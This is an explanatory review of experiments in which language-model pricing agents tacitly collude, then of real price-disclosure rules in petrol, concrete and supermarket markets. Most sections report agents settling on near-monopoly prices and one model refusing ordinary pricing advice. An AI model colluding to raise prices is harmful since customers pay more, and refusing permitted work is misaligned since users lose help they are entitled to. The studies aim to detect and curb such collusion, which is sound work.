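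The model doesn't change during a run, so anything it learns about the market has to be in the table or the notes. With no competitor, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased them after every period.

The prompt doesn't include the demand formula, identify the rival as a program, or mention collusion or retaliation. The sellers can't send each other messages, but they have far more price history than the Q-learning agents, which usually had a memory of only one round.

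The language-model agents also know some economics from the start. When asked, before seeing any market data, whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, they answered yes in all 20 trials. They still priced high, although similar knowledge brought the prices of Asker and colleagues' stateless Q-learning agents down to about the competitive level.

A high price could mean that a model is bad at pricing, so Fish and colleagues first tested five models without a competitor. Only the June 2023 version of GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never did. Two of Claude 2.1's runs ended early because it refused to give pricing advice that might manipulate prices. The main results all come from GPT-4.

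### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both make long-run profit the top priority and instruct the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead encourages risky or aggressive experiments and adds that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. They ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods, with both sellers using the same prompt, and averaged the results over the last 50 periods.

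Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices and profits. With P1, total profits were close to the monopoly level, and some prices were above the monopoly price. With P2, the average price was 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Each P2 seller earned 28.6 a period, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. (These profits are 100 times those in the original market because Fish and colleagues scaled up the quantities.) On scales where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome, P2 had a price index of 0.48 and a profit gain of 0.55.

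Q-learning has no comparable sensitivity to wording. A shopkeeper could write either prompt without thinking of collusion. When a seller given prompt P1 faced one given prompt P2, both still priced above the competitive level, but the P2 seller charged less and earned more.

Fish and colleagues also reworded P2 to tell the sellers that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In theory, less patient sellers should price lower, as the Q-learning agents did. Over 12 runs, however, the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. The test is weak because the new wording doesn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit. A seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers profit sooner, and is easily patient enough to sustain the monopoly price in this market.

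### Do the agents keep prices high to avoid price wars?

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war. Nearly all of these are about avoiding one, and 60 per cent come from P1 sellers. A model's written plans may not determine its prices, so Fish and colleagues altered the plans to see whether the prices changed.

The experimenters reset finished runs to an early period, from the 2nd to the 13th. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence warning against setting off a price war, erased its insights, and had the model choose a price given the same market history. Over 3,024 trials, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the new sentence recommended undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. The experimenters erased the insights in both cases, so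 the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

Warnings about price wars therefore raise the next price. The effect was larger for P2 sellers (0.058) than for P1 sellers (0.020), and Fish and colleagues infer that P1 sellers already tend to avoid price wars, even when their plans don't mention them. But the trials cover only the opening periods and each measures a single price, so they don't show what keeps prices high 200 periods later.

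For the later periods, Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price depends on both sellers' previous prices. With P1, the estimate is

next price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price.

The positive weight on the rival's price is consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and the weight on the seller's own price means any punishment fades gradually. With P2, both weights are smaller, at 0.280 and 0.022.

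A punishment this mild would not deter a price cut. Suppose both P1 sellers charge 1.80, and one drops to 1.70 for a single period and then returns to 1.80. By the demand formula, it earns about 2.8 extra in that period. Its rival lowers its price by 0.0103 in the next period, and the reduction then shrinks to 48.4 per cent of its previous size each period, for a total of 0.020. These reductions cost the first seller only about 1.1, so the cut is profitable. A large cut might meet a harsher response than this average, which mostly reflects ordinary price movements. The weight on the rival's price could also overstate the response if both prices tended to drift in the same direction.

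The forced price-cut test on Q-learning agents gives stronger evidence than the language-model experiments, because Calvano and colleagues could calculate that the cut usually lost money. Fish and colleagues could have restarted a run from any period and forced a cut, but they didn't. They would have needed many repetitions to estimate the effect on profits, because a language model can answer the same prompt with different prices and has no table of rules from which to calculate long-run profits exactly.

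Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the agents' plans affect prices than for the claim that rivals would punish a price cut. If GPT-4 sellers keep prices high to avoid price wars that their rivals would not start, they could earn more by cutting them. The outcome would then be closer to spurious than to genuine collusion.

### Repetitions with other models

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, using the same prompts and number of runs. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but prices under both prompts were further from the monopoly level than in the original experiment. With P1, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With P2, the average price was below the competitive level, and 29 per cent of runs ended above it.

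Garra also estimated how sellers respond to past prices. The table compares these estimates with those for GPT-4. The last column shows the sum of the price reductions that would follow if a rival cut its price by 0.10 for one period and then restored it.

| Model and prompt | Weight on own last price | Weight on rival's last price | Total response to a cut of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.020 |
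| GPT-4, P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P1 | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.095 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, P2 | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.096 |

DeepSeek's total response with P1 would be strong enough to make such a cut unprofitable. But its response was almost the same with both prompts, and only P1 led to prices above the competitive level on average. GPT-4 responded much less than DeepSeek and priced higher. The strength of retaliation therefore doesn't explain the price differences between these four cases. The DeepSeek totals are imprecise because a small error in the weight on a seller's own price changes the total a lot when that weight is close to 1.

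Garra also found ways to lower prices without hiding the rival's price history. In a smaller set of runs, seven for each prompt and treatment, P1 sellers had a price index of 0.57. A sentence in the prompt warning that a regulator was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24. Deducting a penalty from sellers' profits when prices stayed high reduced it to 0.08, even though the prompt didn't mention the penalty.

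Some newer models don't price high. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic tests for language models, ran the same market with seven models. The agents used tools to look up past prices, including the rival's, and to keep notes. GPT-4o had the highest price index, at 0.71, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.42), GPT-4.1 (0.32), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.29), Claude 4 Sonnet (0.14) and GPT-5 (0.04). The index counts runs below the competitive price as 0 and runs above the monopoly price as 1, so GPT-5's score means nearly all its runs ended close to or below the competitive price. GPT-5 also found the best price in all three of its runs without a competitor, so its low score is probably not due to poor pricing skills.

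Each company's newer models scored lower than its older ones, but this trend didn't continue to GPT-5.2. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their original experiment with GPT-5.2, using P1 and a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, a price index of about 0.70. GPT-5 had run at its default reasoning setting and with a different arrangement of notes and data, so the gap between the two results may not come from the models themselves.

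Average profit with GPT-5.2 was 27.2, a profit gain of 0.43. If both sellers had charged the average price of 1.79 in every run, each would have earned about 32.5. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between runs or between the two sellers, and the average price overstates how closely these markets resembled successful cartels.

### High prices with little retaliation

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the same kind of market with more sellers. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, and each could see all four sellers' prices from the last 20. Lee used the cheapest models available from four companies in September 2026, at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may not apply to the most capable models of that time.

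Each model first competed against copies of itself in 20 runs. On a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent the monopoly profit, the average profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent for DeepSeek Flash. Four Q-learning sellers reached 56 per cent in the study by Calvano and colleagues. GPT-5 nano's profit gain was −15 per cent because its sellers charged too much and lost too many customers. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05.

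The Claude and Gemini sellers settled on high prices with little punishment. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for up to 30 periods before levelling off, typically with all four sellers charging the same price to the cent. In four Gemini runs, prices settled at the opening level of 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

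During the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. Later they did so only 22 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. Some of the undercuts Lee counted were as small as one cent and may not have been worth responding to, but the low rates still make it doubtful that steady retaliation kept these prices high.

How often sellers' notes mentioned price wars was also a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek's notes mentioned them in 53 per cent of periods and Claude's in only 4 per cent, yet Claude sellers earned much more than DeepSeek sellers when each faced copies of themselves. With GPT-4, however, the prompt that led to higher prices also led to more concern about price wars.

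Results from markets where all sellers use the same model don't predict what happens when sellers use different models. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had a profit gain of 92 per cent, higher than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. With one seller using each of the four models, the gain was only 2 per cent.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) gave language-model sellers the kind of price history that Fish and colleagues had used, in a market where customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Prices were lower than with differentiated products, but still above the competitive level.

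Two of their other experiments suggest how the agents use a rival's prices. In the first, the rival was a simple program that raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after failing to make one. From period 3, the language-model seller charged the same price as the program, so both made sales and the program kept raising its price. Both sellers reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there.

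In the second, the rival was a learning program that priced one or two steps below the language-model seller's high price. The language-model seller kept that price for about 200 periods before abandoning it, and the program earned 71 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over all 300 periods. The Q-learning agents in the forced price-cut test retaliated in the next round.

Bichler and colleagues ran the first of these experiments only once, so it shows that its result is possible but not how common it is. Together with Lee's results, though, it suggests that language-model sellers may use rivals' past prices more to settle on a common high price than to punish price cuts. If so, hiding past prices could lower what sellers charge by making a common price harder to find, even among sellers that rarely retaliate.

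## Language-model sellers from whom rivals' prices are hidden

If language-model sellers use each other's price histories to settle on a common high price, hiding those histories should lower prices even where no seller retaliates. Two studies tested this in the logit market that most of the earlier simulations used. Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of two sellers, and Bichler and colleagues hid them from both. Average prices fell in both studies, but by very different amounts, and some results in the same papers suggest the opposite.

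### Hiding prices from one seller

Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model trained to reason before it answers. Their prompts were much like Fish and colleagues', but also set a discount factor of 0.95. In the baseline market, each seller saw the other's past prices. In a second market, one seller still saw its rival's past prices, but the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. They ran each market ten times. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

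When both sellers saw each other's prices, they settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price of 1.47. When one of them saw only its own data, the average was 1.58, 7 per cent above the competitive price. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from about 0.73 to 0.23. The standard deviation between runs was 0.027 in the first market and 0.007 in the second, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

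One run shows how this happened. In round 2 the blind seller, which could not see its rival's prices, chose 1.60 and wrote that it would keep its price unchanged because it had no data on the other seller. The seeing seller tried 1.65 in round 7, but the blind seller did not follow. In round 41 the seeing seller tried 1.55 to test whether a lower price would sell more. It noticed that the blind seller was still charging 1.60, kept undercutting it, and settled at 1.55.

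The demand formula shows why this paid. Against a rival at 1.60, the seeing seller earns 0.263 a round at 1.65, 0.272 at 1.60 and 0.277 at 1.55, which is almost the most it could earn. The rival can't see the cut and so doesn't respond to it, and the patience condition predicts that a seller will undercut in that situation. Yet the seeing seller's data advantage leaves it with about 15 per cent less profit than in the baseline market, where each seller earns about 0.327 if both charge 1.80. Its owner would therefore have a reason to make its prices easy for the other seller to find.

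The blind seller's own sales gave it some evidence of the cut. Demand in this market doesn't vary at random, so while the seller held its price at 1.60, any change in its sales had to come from its rival. By the formula, the rival's move from 1.60 to 1.55 reduces the blind seller's sales by 9 per cent. A model that made better use of its sales figures could have retaliated without seeing its rival's prices. The blind seller could also have raised its profit by 3 per cent by cutting its price to about 1.51, so part of the remaining price increase seems to come from a failure to experiment.

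The blind seller might have reacted eventually, but the runs may have ended too early to show it. A run could end once prices settled, and prices of 1.55 and 1.60 are close enough to count as settled. Runs with a blind seller lasted 151 rounds on average. In the experiments of Bichler and colleagues, the language-model seller that faced an undercutting program took about 200 rounds to give up its high price.

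Keppo and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per market. The average price was 57 per cent above the competitive level when both sellers saw their rival's prices and 42 per cent above it when only one did. The drop of 0.225 was the same as with DeepSeek, but it was only about a quarter of the markup over the competitive level, compared with about two-thirds for DeepSeek.

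Both GPT-5-mini prices, 2.31 and 2.09, are above the monopoly price of 1.92, so cutting them toward that level would raise the sellers' joint profit. If both sellers charged the average price, each would earn about 0.24 a round with full information and 0.32 with one seller blind. Hiding the data would then have helped both customers and sellers, whereas a cartel that lost its means of enforcement would be expected to lose profit. GPT-5-mini also priced too low when the prompt set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current round's profit mattered. Two sellers then charged 1.05, barely above cost and well below the competitive price.

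In a further test, hiding the rival's price from one seller had the opposite effect and raised the average price. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices fell to 1.04 if both sellers saw each other's prices but only to 1.44 if one of them did not, in five runs per market. Sellers trying to compete may use each other's prices to keep undercutting, which is harder for a seller that can't see its rival's price. Keppo and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

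In all of these comparisons, one seller has full information. Such an imbalance can arise without any regulation. Keppo and colleagues point out that data companies such as NielsenIQ sell detailed prices to premium clients and only category-level figures to others. A general ban on using competitors' prices would deprive both sellers of this information, and Keppo and colleagues did not test such a market.

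### Hiding prices from both sellers

Bichler and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They started from the design of Fish and colleagues, using the P1 prompt and a raw history, which lists each of the last 100 rounds. They changed what both sellers saw or how the sellers set prices, and ran each version five times.

One change removed the rival's price from the history. Another replaced the raw history with a summary, which has one row for each price the seller has charged. Each row shows how many rounds the seller charged that price, its average sales and profit in those rounds and, unless hidden, the rival's average price. The summary also includes some information on recent results, but the seller can no longer follow the two prices from one round to the next.

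In the last two versions in the table, the model assigned probabilities to 21 listed prices, and software used those probabilities to draw the actual price. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The benchmarks for the last two rows are slightly adjusted because the list contains neither price exactly. The profit gain, calculated from the paper's welfare figures, is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

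| What both sellers see and do | Price index | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history with rival's price | 0.97 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Raw history, rival's price hidden | 0.56 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Summary with rival's average price | 0.53 | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| Summary, rival's price hidden | 0.31 | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| Same, choosing probabilities | 0.24 | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| Same, deciding every 50 rounds | 0.14 | 1.53 | 0.19 |

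Hiding the rival's price cut the index by a little over 40 per cent, whether the sellers had a raw history or a summary. Summarising the history cut it by about as much, even though sellers could still see the rival's average price. This resembles the result for Q-learning agents that saw averaged prices. No version reached the competitive price. The last version, which combined all the changes, had an index of 0.14 over the final 100 rounds and 0.13 over the final third of the run.

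The average for hidden prices is the least certain, with a standard error of roughly 0.1, because its five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. The highest run was within the range of the original version, whose five runs fell between 0.92 and 1.01, so two sellers that can't see each other's prices may still end up close to the monopoly price. With summaries, every run ended below the original version's range.

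The amount of history the sellers saw mattered less than its form. Sellers that chose from the list of prices and saw only the last five rounds, including the rival's prices, had an index of 1.13. Choosing from a list or setting probabilities also didn't lower prices, as long as the sellers kept a raw history that included the rival's prices. Deciding only once every 50 rounds didn't lower prices either, although each seller made just two decisions in the final 100 rounds of those runs.

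Prices could also have fallen because the sellers were confused. To check this, Bichler and colleagues calculated how much the two sellers could gain in a single round if each switched to its best reply to the other's prices. The combined gain was between about 14 and 18 in the original version and the others that kept prices high, compared with a total profit of 67 in the original version. The gain was 7 when the rival's price was hidden, and between 0.8 and 2.8 when hidden prices were combined with summaries. The sellers with the least information were the closest to competing as theory predicts.

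The price paths are consistent with sellers using the history to find a common price. Sellers repeated their previous price in 92 per cent of their last 50 decisions in the original version, and in 55 per cent when prices were hidden and a summary was provided. When only the rival's price was hidden, prices never settled, and the final 100 rounds contained an average of 69 different prices. These results do not rule out retaliation, because neither paper tested how rivals responded when a seller was forced to cut its price.

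Bichler and colleagues also searched the sellers' notes for phrases about the rival, such as following its price or avoiding a price war. These appeared in 98 per cent of notes in the original version, 45 per cent when the price was hidden, 82 per cent with summaries, and between 3 and 6 per cent in versions that combined both changes with listed prices or probabilities. Sellers with summaries wrote about their rivals far more often than sellers with hidden prices but charged about the same, so a decline in such phrases is a poor measure of how far prices will fall.

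### A blind seller beside a high-priced rival

The effect of hiding prices also depends on what the other seller does. Bichler and colleagues paired two differently designed Gemini sellers in a market where customers buy 1,000 units from the cheaper seller, or 500 from each if the prices are equal. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and no customer pays more than 0.36. The listed prices are 0.013 apart, and any shared price up to 0.126 is competitive.

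One seller had the raw history, always saw its rival's price and could charge any price. The other saw a summary and chose probabilities for the listed prices. When the second seller also saw its rival's price, both moved to the top of the range after about 45 rounds. In the final 100 rounds, the first seller always charged 0.36. The second charged the same price two-thirds of the time and one step less in the other rounds, when it won the whole market. The clearing price (the lower of the two) averaged 0.356, and the second seller earned 66 per cent of the profit.

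When Bichler and colleagues hid the first seller's price from the second, the clearing price averaged 0.26. Prices now rose and fell repeatedly. The first seller kept returning to a high price, the second followed at a lower one, and the first occasionally undercut it to win back customers. The second seller earned 71 per cent of the profit, more than when it could see the first seller's price. Customers received 39 per cent of the total gains from trade instead of 2 per cent, but still paid far more than the competitive price.

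The blind seller could raise its price along with its rival's because its own sales showed roughly what the rival was charging. For example, if it charges 0.230 and sells all 1,000 units, the rival must be charging more, so a slightly higher price might also sell. If it sells 500, the rival is charging exactly 0.230. If it sells nothing, the rival is cheaper, and any higher price would also have sold nothing. The prompt doesn't explain these rules, but the seller can learn from its results that it keeps selling as it raises its price. Similar reasoning from a seller's own sales brought prices down in the Q-learning simulations of Asker and colleagues, but here it led the blind seller to raise its price because its rival was charging a high one.

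Other combinations reacted less. The table shows average clearing prices over the final 100 rounds. The first seller in each market was fully informed, and the table compares prices by what the other sellers saw.

| Other sellers in the market | Rivals' prices visible | Rivals' prices hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One with a summary, choosing probabilities | 0.356 | 0.260 |
| One with a summary, choosing a single price | 0.279 | 0.254 |
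| Two with summaries, choosing probabilities | 0.118 | 0.112 |

With three sellers, prices were already near the competitive level, so hiding rivals' prices could not lower them much further. Every figure in this table comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, and even the fall from 0.356 to 0.260 shows only that a fall of that size can happen.

### Software that uses rivals' prices to compete

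Hiding prices can also slow competition. Bichler and colleagues tested seven conventional learning programs in the same winner-takes-all market, in all 28 pairings, with ten runs of 10 million rounds each. Three of the programs use the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned, as some of Asker and colleagues' Q-learning agents do. If the rival charged 0.256, for example, such a program can calculate that 0.243 would have earned 143, 0.256 would have earned 78, and any higher price would have earned nothing. The other four learn only from the profit they made.

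Markets with two of these better-informed programs reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. The median was 50,000 rounds with one such program and about 640,000 with none. At one price a minute, 10,000 rounds take a week and 640,000 take more than 14 months. If software like this became common, a ban on using rivals' prices could leave customers paying high prices for much longer.

The comparison is limited as evidence about such a ban because it tests different programs instead of testing the same program with and without the rival's price data. Every program had access to the rival's price. One of the slower ones, a reinforcement-learning method called PPO, took that price into account when choosing its own but did not calculate what it would have earned at other prices. How a program uses the data therefore matters, as well as whether it has them.

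Given enough time, 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices, including most of the pairings in which both sellers learned only from their own profit. In two of the three exceptions, at least one seller used UCB, the method whose price experiments tend to coincide. The pairing of two UCB sellers ended at 0.343, close to the ceiling. The third exception paired PPO with one of the programs that calculate what other prices would have earned, and it ended at 0.219.

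The same kind of calculation can keep a language-model seller's prices down. In the logit market, Bichler and colleagues matched a fully informed Gemini seller with two versions of regret matching, a method that shifts towards prices that would have earned more. Gemini's price index was 0.04 over five runs against the version that used Gemini's price to evaluate every alternative, and 0.57 over two runs against the version that learned only from its own profit. Other methods can also bring prices down, since Gemini's index was fairly low, between 0.19 and 0.36, against four other programs that don't evaluate every alternative.

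### Why the size of the effect varies

The two studies agree most clearly on the logit market with ordinary profit-seeking prompts, where hiding the rival's price lowered the average price with DeepSeek, GPT-5-mini and Gemini. The size of the drop is much less certain. More runs of the same experiments would only partly help, because Keppo and colleagues' results hardly varied between runs with the same model but differed greatly between models.

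Hiding the rival's prices from one DeepSeek seller lowered the price index by 0.50, more than the 0.41 reduction from hiding them from both Gemini sellers. The models and prompts differ, so this comparison may mean little. But hiding prices from both sellers could have a smaller effect. The DeepSeek seller that could still see its rival's prices undercut the rival after observing that its price never moved. When neither seller can see the other's prices, each has to discover by experiment that a lower price would be more profitable. The DeepSeek result therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a rule that applies to all sellers.

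A blind seller's price also depends on the prices its opponents charge. In their winner-takes-all market, Bichler and colleagues ran a version of the blind seller that saw summaries and chose new probabilities every 25 rounds. Against a copy of itself, the price averaged 0.113, which is competitive. Against four conventional programs that were still experimenting with high prices, it averaged between 0.142 and 0.173. Each average comes from ten runs. When a similar blind seller that decided every round competed with the fully informed Gemini seller, the clearing price ended at 0.26.

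Bichler and colleagues could imitate the blind seller of those ten-run experiments with a simple rule. The rule puts somewhat more than half of its weight on recently charged prices and most of the rest on prices that have recently earned well, and it is cautious about prices above its current range. In simulations, it ended within 0.02 of the language model's price on average. Two sellers that follow such a rule tend to push each other's prices down, since each loses its sales whenever the other is cheaper. If the rival instead keeps its price high, a seller following the rule learns that high prices sell.

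## Petrol and other markets where price disclosure changed

Customers in the simulations always know every price, so a change in what sellers can see affects only the sellers. Real disclosure rules usually affect customers too. A website that lists petrol prices helps drivers find the cheapest station, which makes a price cut more profitable. It also shows each station what its rivals charge, which helps it match or punish a cut. The net effect depends on how much drivers and stations each use the list.

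Governments have changed price disclosure in several markets, and economists have measured what happened when real firms, whose customers could shop around, gained or lost the ability to see each other's prices. People or simple rules, not learning agents, set most of these prices, so the cases can't show how Q-learning or language-model sellers would have reacted.

### How informed customers change the temptation to undercut

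Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, describes both effects in a model of two petrol stations at opposite ends of a street. A share φ of drivers know both prices and weigh them against the distance. The rest know neither price and split evenly between the stations. If the stations are equally good and fuel costs them nothing, the competitive price is t/φ, where t is a driver's cost of travelling the length of the street. With t = 1, this price is 2 if half of the drivers know the prices and 1 if all of them do.

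Suppose both stations charge 3, so each earns 1.50 per driver in the market. If half of the drivers are informed, a station can raise its earnings to 1.56 with the best price cut, and a return to competition would lower them to 1. If all drivers are informed, the best cut raises earnings to 2 and competition lowers them to 0.50. Informing the other half of the drivers therefore multiplies the gain from undercutting by eight but only doubles the loss from punishment, so the high price becomes harder to sustain. Faster detection makes the high price easier to sustain, because it shortens the time in which the cheaper station profits from its cut.

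In this example, stations could sustain the price of 3 even if each took ten years to notice a cut, provided that punishment is permanent and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year. Faster detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for a quick rise in prices. Published prices may matter more by helping sellers find a higher price that they can all charge, as they seemed to do for some language-model sellers.

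### Secret discounts in Danish concrete

In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. The Danish competition authority thought contractors would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoices from 18 plants in three regions. Roughly every quarter, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices for two grades of concrete.

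*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that the average price of the two grades instead rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. Around the city of Aarhus, most of the increase came between April and July, soon after the authority released its first figures. Prices at the four main plants there had differed from their average by up to 30 per cent, but by late 1995 they were within about 2 to 4 per cent of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

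The study has no proper comparison group, because the authority refused to release its earlier data and Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions where it published nothing. They instead checked whether demand or costs could explain the price rise. Concrete production grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level, and plants had used only about 41 per cent of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher. Wages hardly changed, and cement became cheaper.

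Regional differences also suggest that publication raised prices. Prices rose most in Aarhus, where the plants whose prices were published supplied nearly the whole market. They rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much. A national building boom would not obviously produce that pattern.

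The published figures were about three months old and partly averaged, so they would have been a poor guide to current prices for a contractor buying concrete, but they still showed which plants had been giving discounts. In the simulations with averaged prices, Q-learning agents found retaliation hard to learn. Concrete makers already understood discounts and didn't need to discover retaliation by trial and error, so old or averaged data may hinder people less than it hinders such agents.

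The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways, which found that freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of individual contracts.

### Petrol prices and the drivers who looked them up

Chile offers a better comparison. On 1 March 2012 its government opened a website with the petrol prices of every station in the Santiago region, and stations had to update them within 15 minutes of a change at the pump. The rest of the country joined in stages by July, so Luco could compare stations already on the website with stations not yet on it. The data covered six cities from 2010 to 2013.

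Disclosure raised the margin over wholesale prices and taxes by 6.5 pesos a litre, or about 9 per cent. The estimate stayed between 8 and 11 per cent whichever city Luco left out. It barely changed when he dropped all data after August 2012, so most of the increase came quickly. The main weakness is that the whole country joined within five months, and the cities studied joined in only four groups, which leaves few independent comparisons.

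Margins rose by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas but fell by about 4 per cent in the richest, where people searched more. Luco used location data from a phone app to measure how often people near each station looked up prices. Margins rose with searching where people searched little and fell with it where they searched a lot. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than the average effect. Drivers may search more because they expect high prices, and some of the searches may have come from station managers.

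Prices fell at German petrol stations after September 2013, when stations had to start reporting every price change in real time to a unit of the cartel office, which passes the data on to apps and websites. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) finds that such rules lower prices most when customers previously knew little about prices, many sellers compete, and publicity campaigns tell customers about the data.

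In a summary of an earlier version, Montag compares Germany with France, which did not change its rules at the time. German disclosure lowered the price of petrol by 4 to 6 cents a litre and diesel by 2 to 4 cents, or about 3 and 2 per cent of the pump price. Taxes and crude oil make up most of that price. The reductions were large relative to the part that covers distribution and retail margins, which was only about 10 cents.

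Comparing the two fuels helps to separate disclosure's effect on buyers from its effect on rivals. The same stations sell both, so disclosure gave them much the same view of each other's petrol and diesel prices. But diesel drivers cover about twice the distance that petrol drivers do, so they had more reason to know local prices before the apps existed. They also used the apps more, yet diesel prices fell less. Montag and his co-authors conclude that disclosure helps customers most when they knew little beforehand. The cartel office had already found that German stations watched each other closely, so they learned little from the new rule.

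Petrol stations with no rival within 5 kilometres cut their prices least, and those with more competitors cut them more. Prices fell again where local radio stations read them out. A year after the launch, 44 websites and apps carried the data, and Montag argues that app developers could get the data more easily than in Chile or Australia.

Not everyone in the trade agrees that German drivers gained. Forecourt Trader (2026) reports a talk by the head of a German chain with 100 stations, who said that average prices had not changed meaningfully. Without a comparison group, an observer can easily miss a fall of 2 or 3 per cent when changes in the cost of crude oil move pump prices by much more. The chain's head also said that stations now change prices 20 times a day or more and use automated systems to watch their rivals.

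Two other changes gave customers prices they could use on the spot or when planning a shopping trip. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* studies an Italian motorway that put up signs showing the prices at the next four stations. Before that, drivers had seen no prices in advance. Luco cites a finding that motorway margins fell by 20 per cent on average after such signs appeared. Using several comparison groups, Ater and Rigbi (2018) found in *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* that prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent after Israeli supermarkets had to publish them online. The decline grew as more shoppers used comparison websites.

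### Daily prices and slow coordination in Perth

Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme shows that the effect can also change over time. Since 2001, stations have had to tell the government what they will charge the next day, and they all change their prices at the same time. Drivers can therefore compare tomorrow's prices with today's. Luco cites evidence that drivers in Perth, the state capital, shopped around between stations and between days.

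Petrol retailers eventually learned to use the scheme as well. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces a gradual change over three years. The dominant firms led price increases and experimented with prices until they had created focal points, which are obvious patterns that sellers can follow without talking to each other. Margins rose by about 3.5 cents a litre as the retailers moved to the new pattern between 2010 and 2015. FuelWatch was already nine years old in 2010, so this figure measures the change in the retailers' behaviour, not the difference between Perth with and without FuelWatch.

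Luco says the retailers needed twelve years to learn to coordinate effectively. At one price a day, that is about 4,400 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning agents usually need but far more than the 300 that GPT-4 sellers took to reach high prices. Most evaluations of a new disclosure rule cover much less than twelve years, so an early fall in prices may not last.

Conjeaud and colleagues criticise FuelWatch's fixed timing and contrast it with the German scheme, which published prices but let stations change them at any time. But Germany and Western Australia differ in many other ways.

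In April 2026 Germany adopted a rule like Austria's, under which stations may raise prices only once a day. The German rule sets the time at noon and leaves price disclosure unchanged. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) compares the 14 days before the change with the 14 days after and finds that searching became easier but average margins rose. Four weeks of data from a time of high energy costs are not enough to show whether the rule caused the increase. Unlike Germany, Austria publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, which gives a station a reason to cut its price to appear on the list.

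### Where prices rose and where they fell

The table compares the public schemes by what each side learned from them.

| Market | New information for buyers | New information for rivals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Prices about three months old | Previously secret discounts | Prices up 15 to 20% |
| Chilean petrol | Current prices, which many drivers did not look up | Current prices across the whole city | Margins up 9%, but down in some areas with much searching |
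| Perth petrol | Today's and tomorrow's prices | Every rival's price, with changes at a fixed time | Margins up 3.5 cents a litre about a decade later |
| German petrol | Current prices through dozens of apps and websites | Little, as stations already watched each other | Prices down about 2 to 3% |
| Italian motorway petrol | Prices of the next four stations | Probably little, as stations had few rivals to watch | Margins down 20% |
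| Israeli supermarkets | Prices through comparison websites | Rivals' full price lists | Prices down 4 to 5% |

Prices fell where many buyers used information that was new to them, and rose where sellers learned more than buyers did or where buyers ignored available information. Comparisons within Chile and within Germany are better evidence for this than comparisons between countries, because they hold the disclosure rule constant. In Israel, the buyers' behaviour fits this pattern, although supermarkets also gained a great deal of information about each other.

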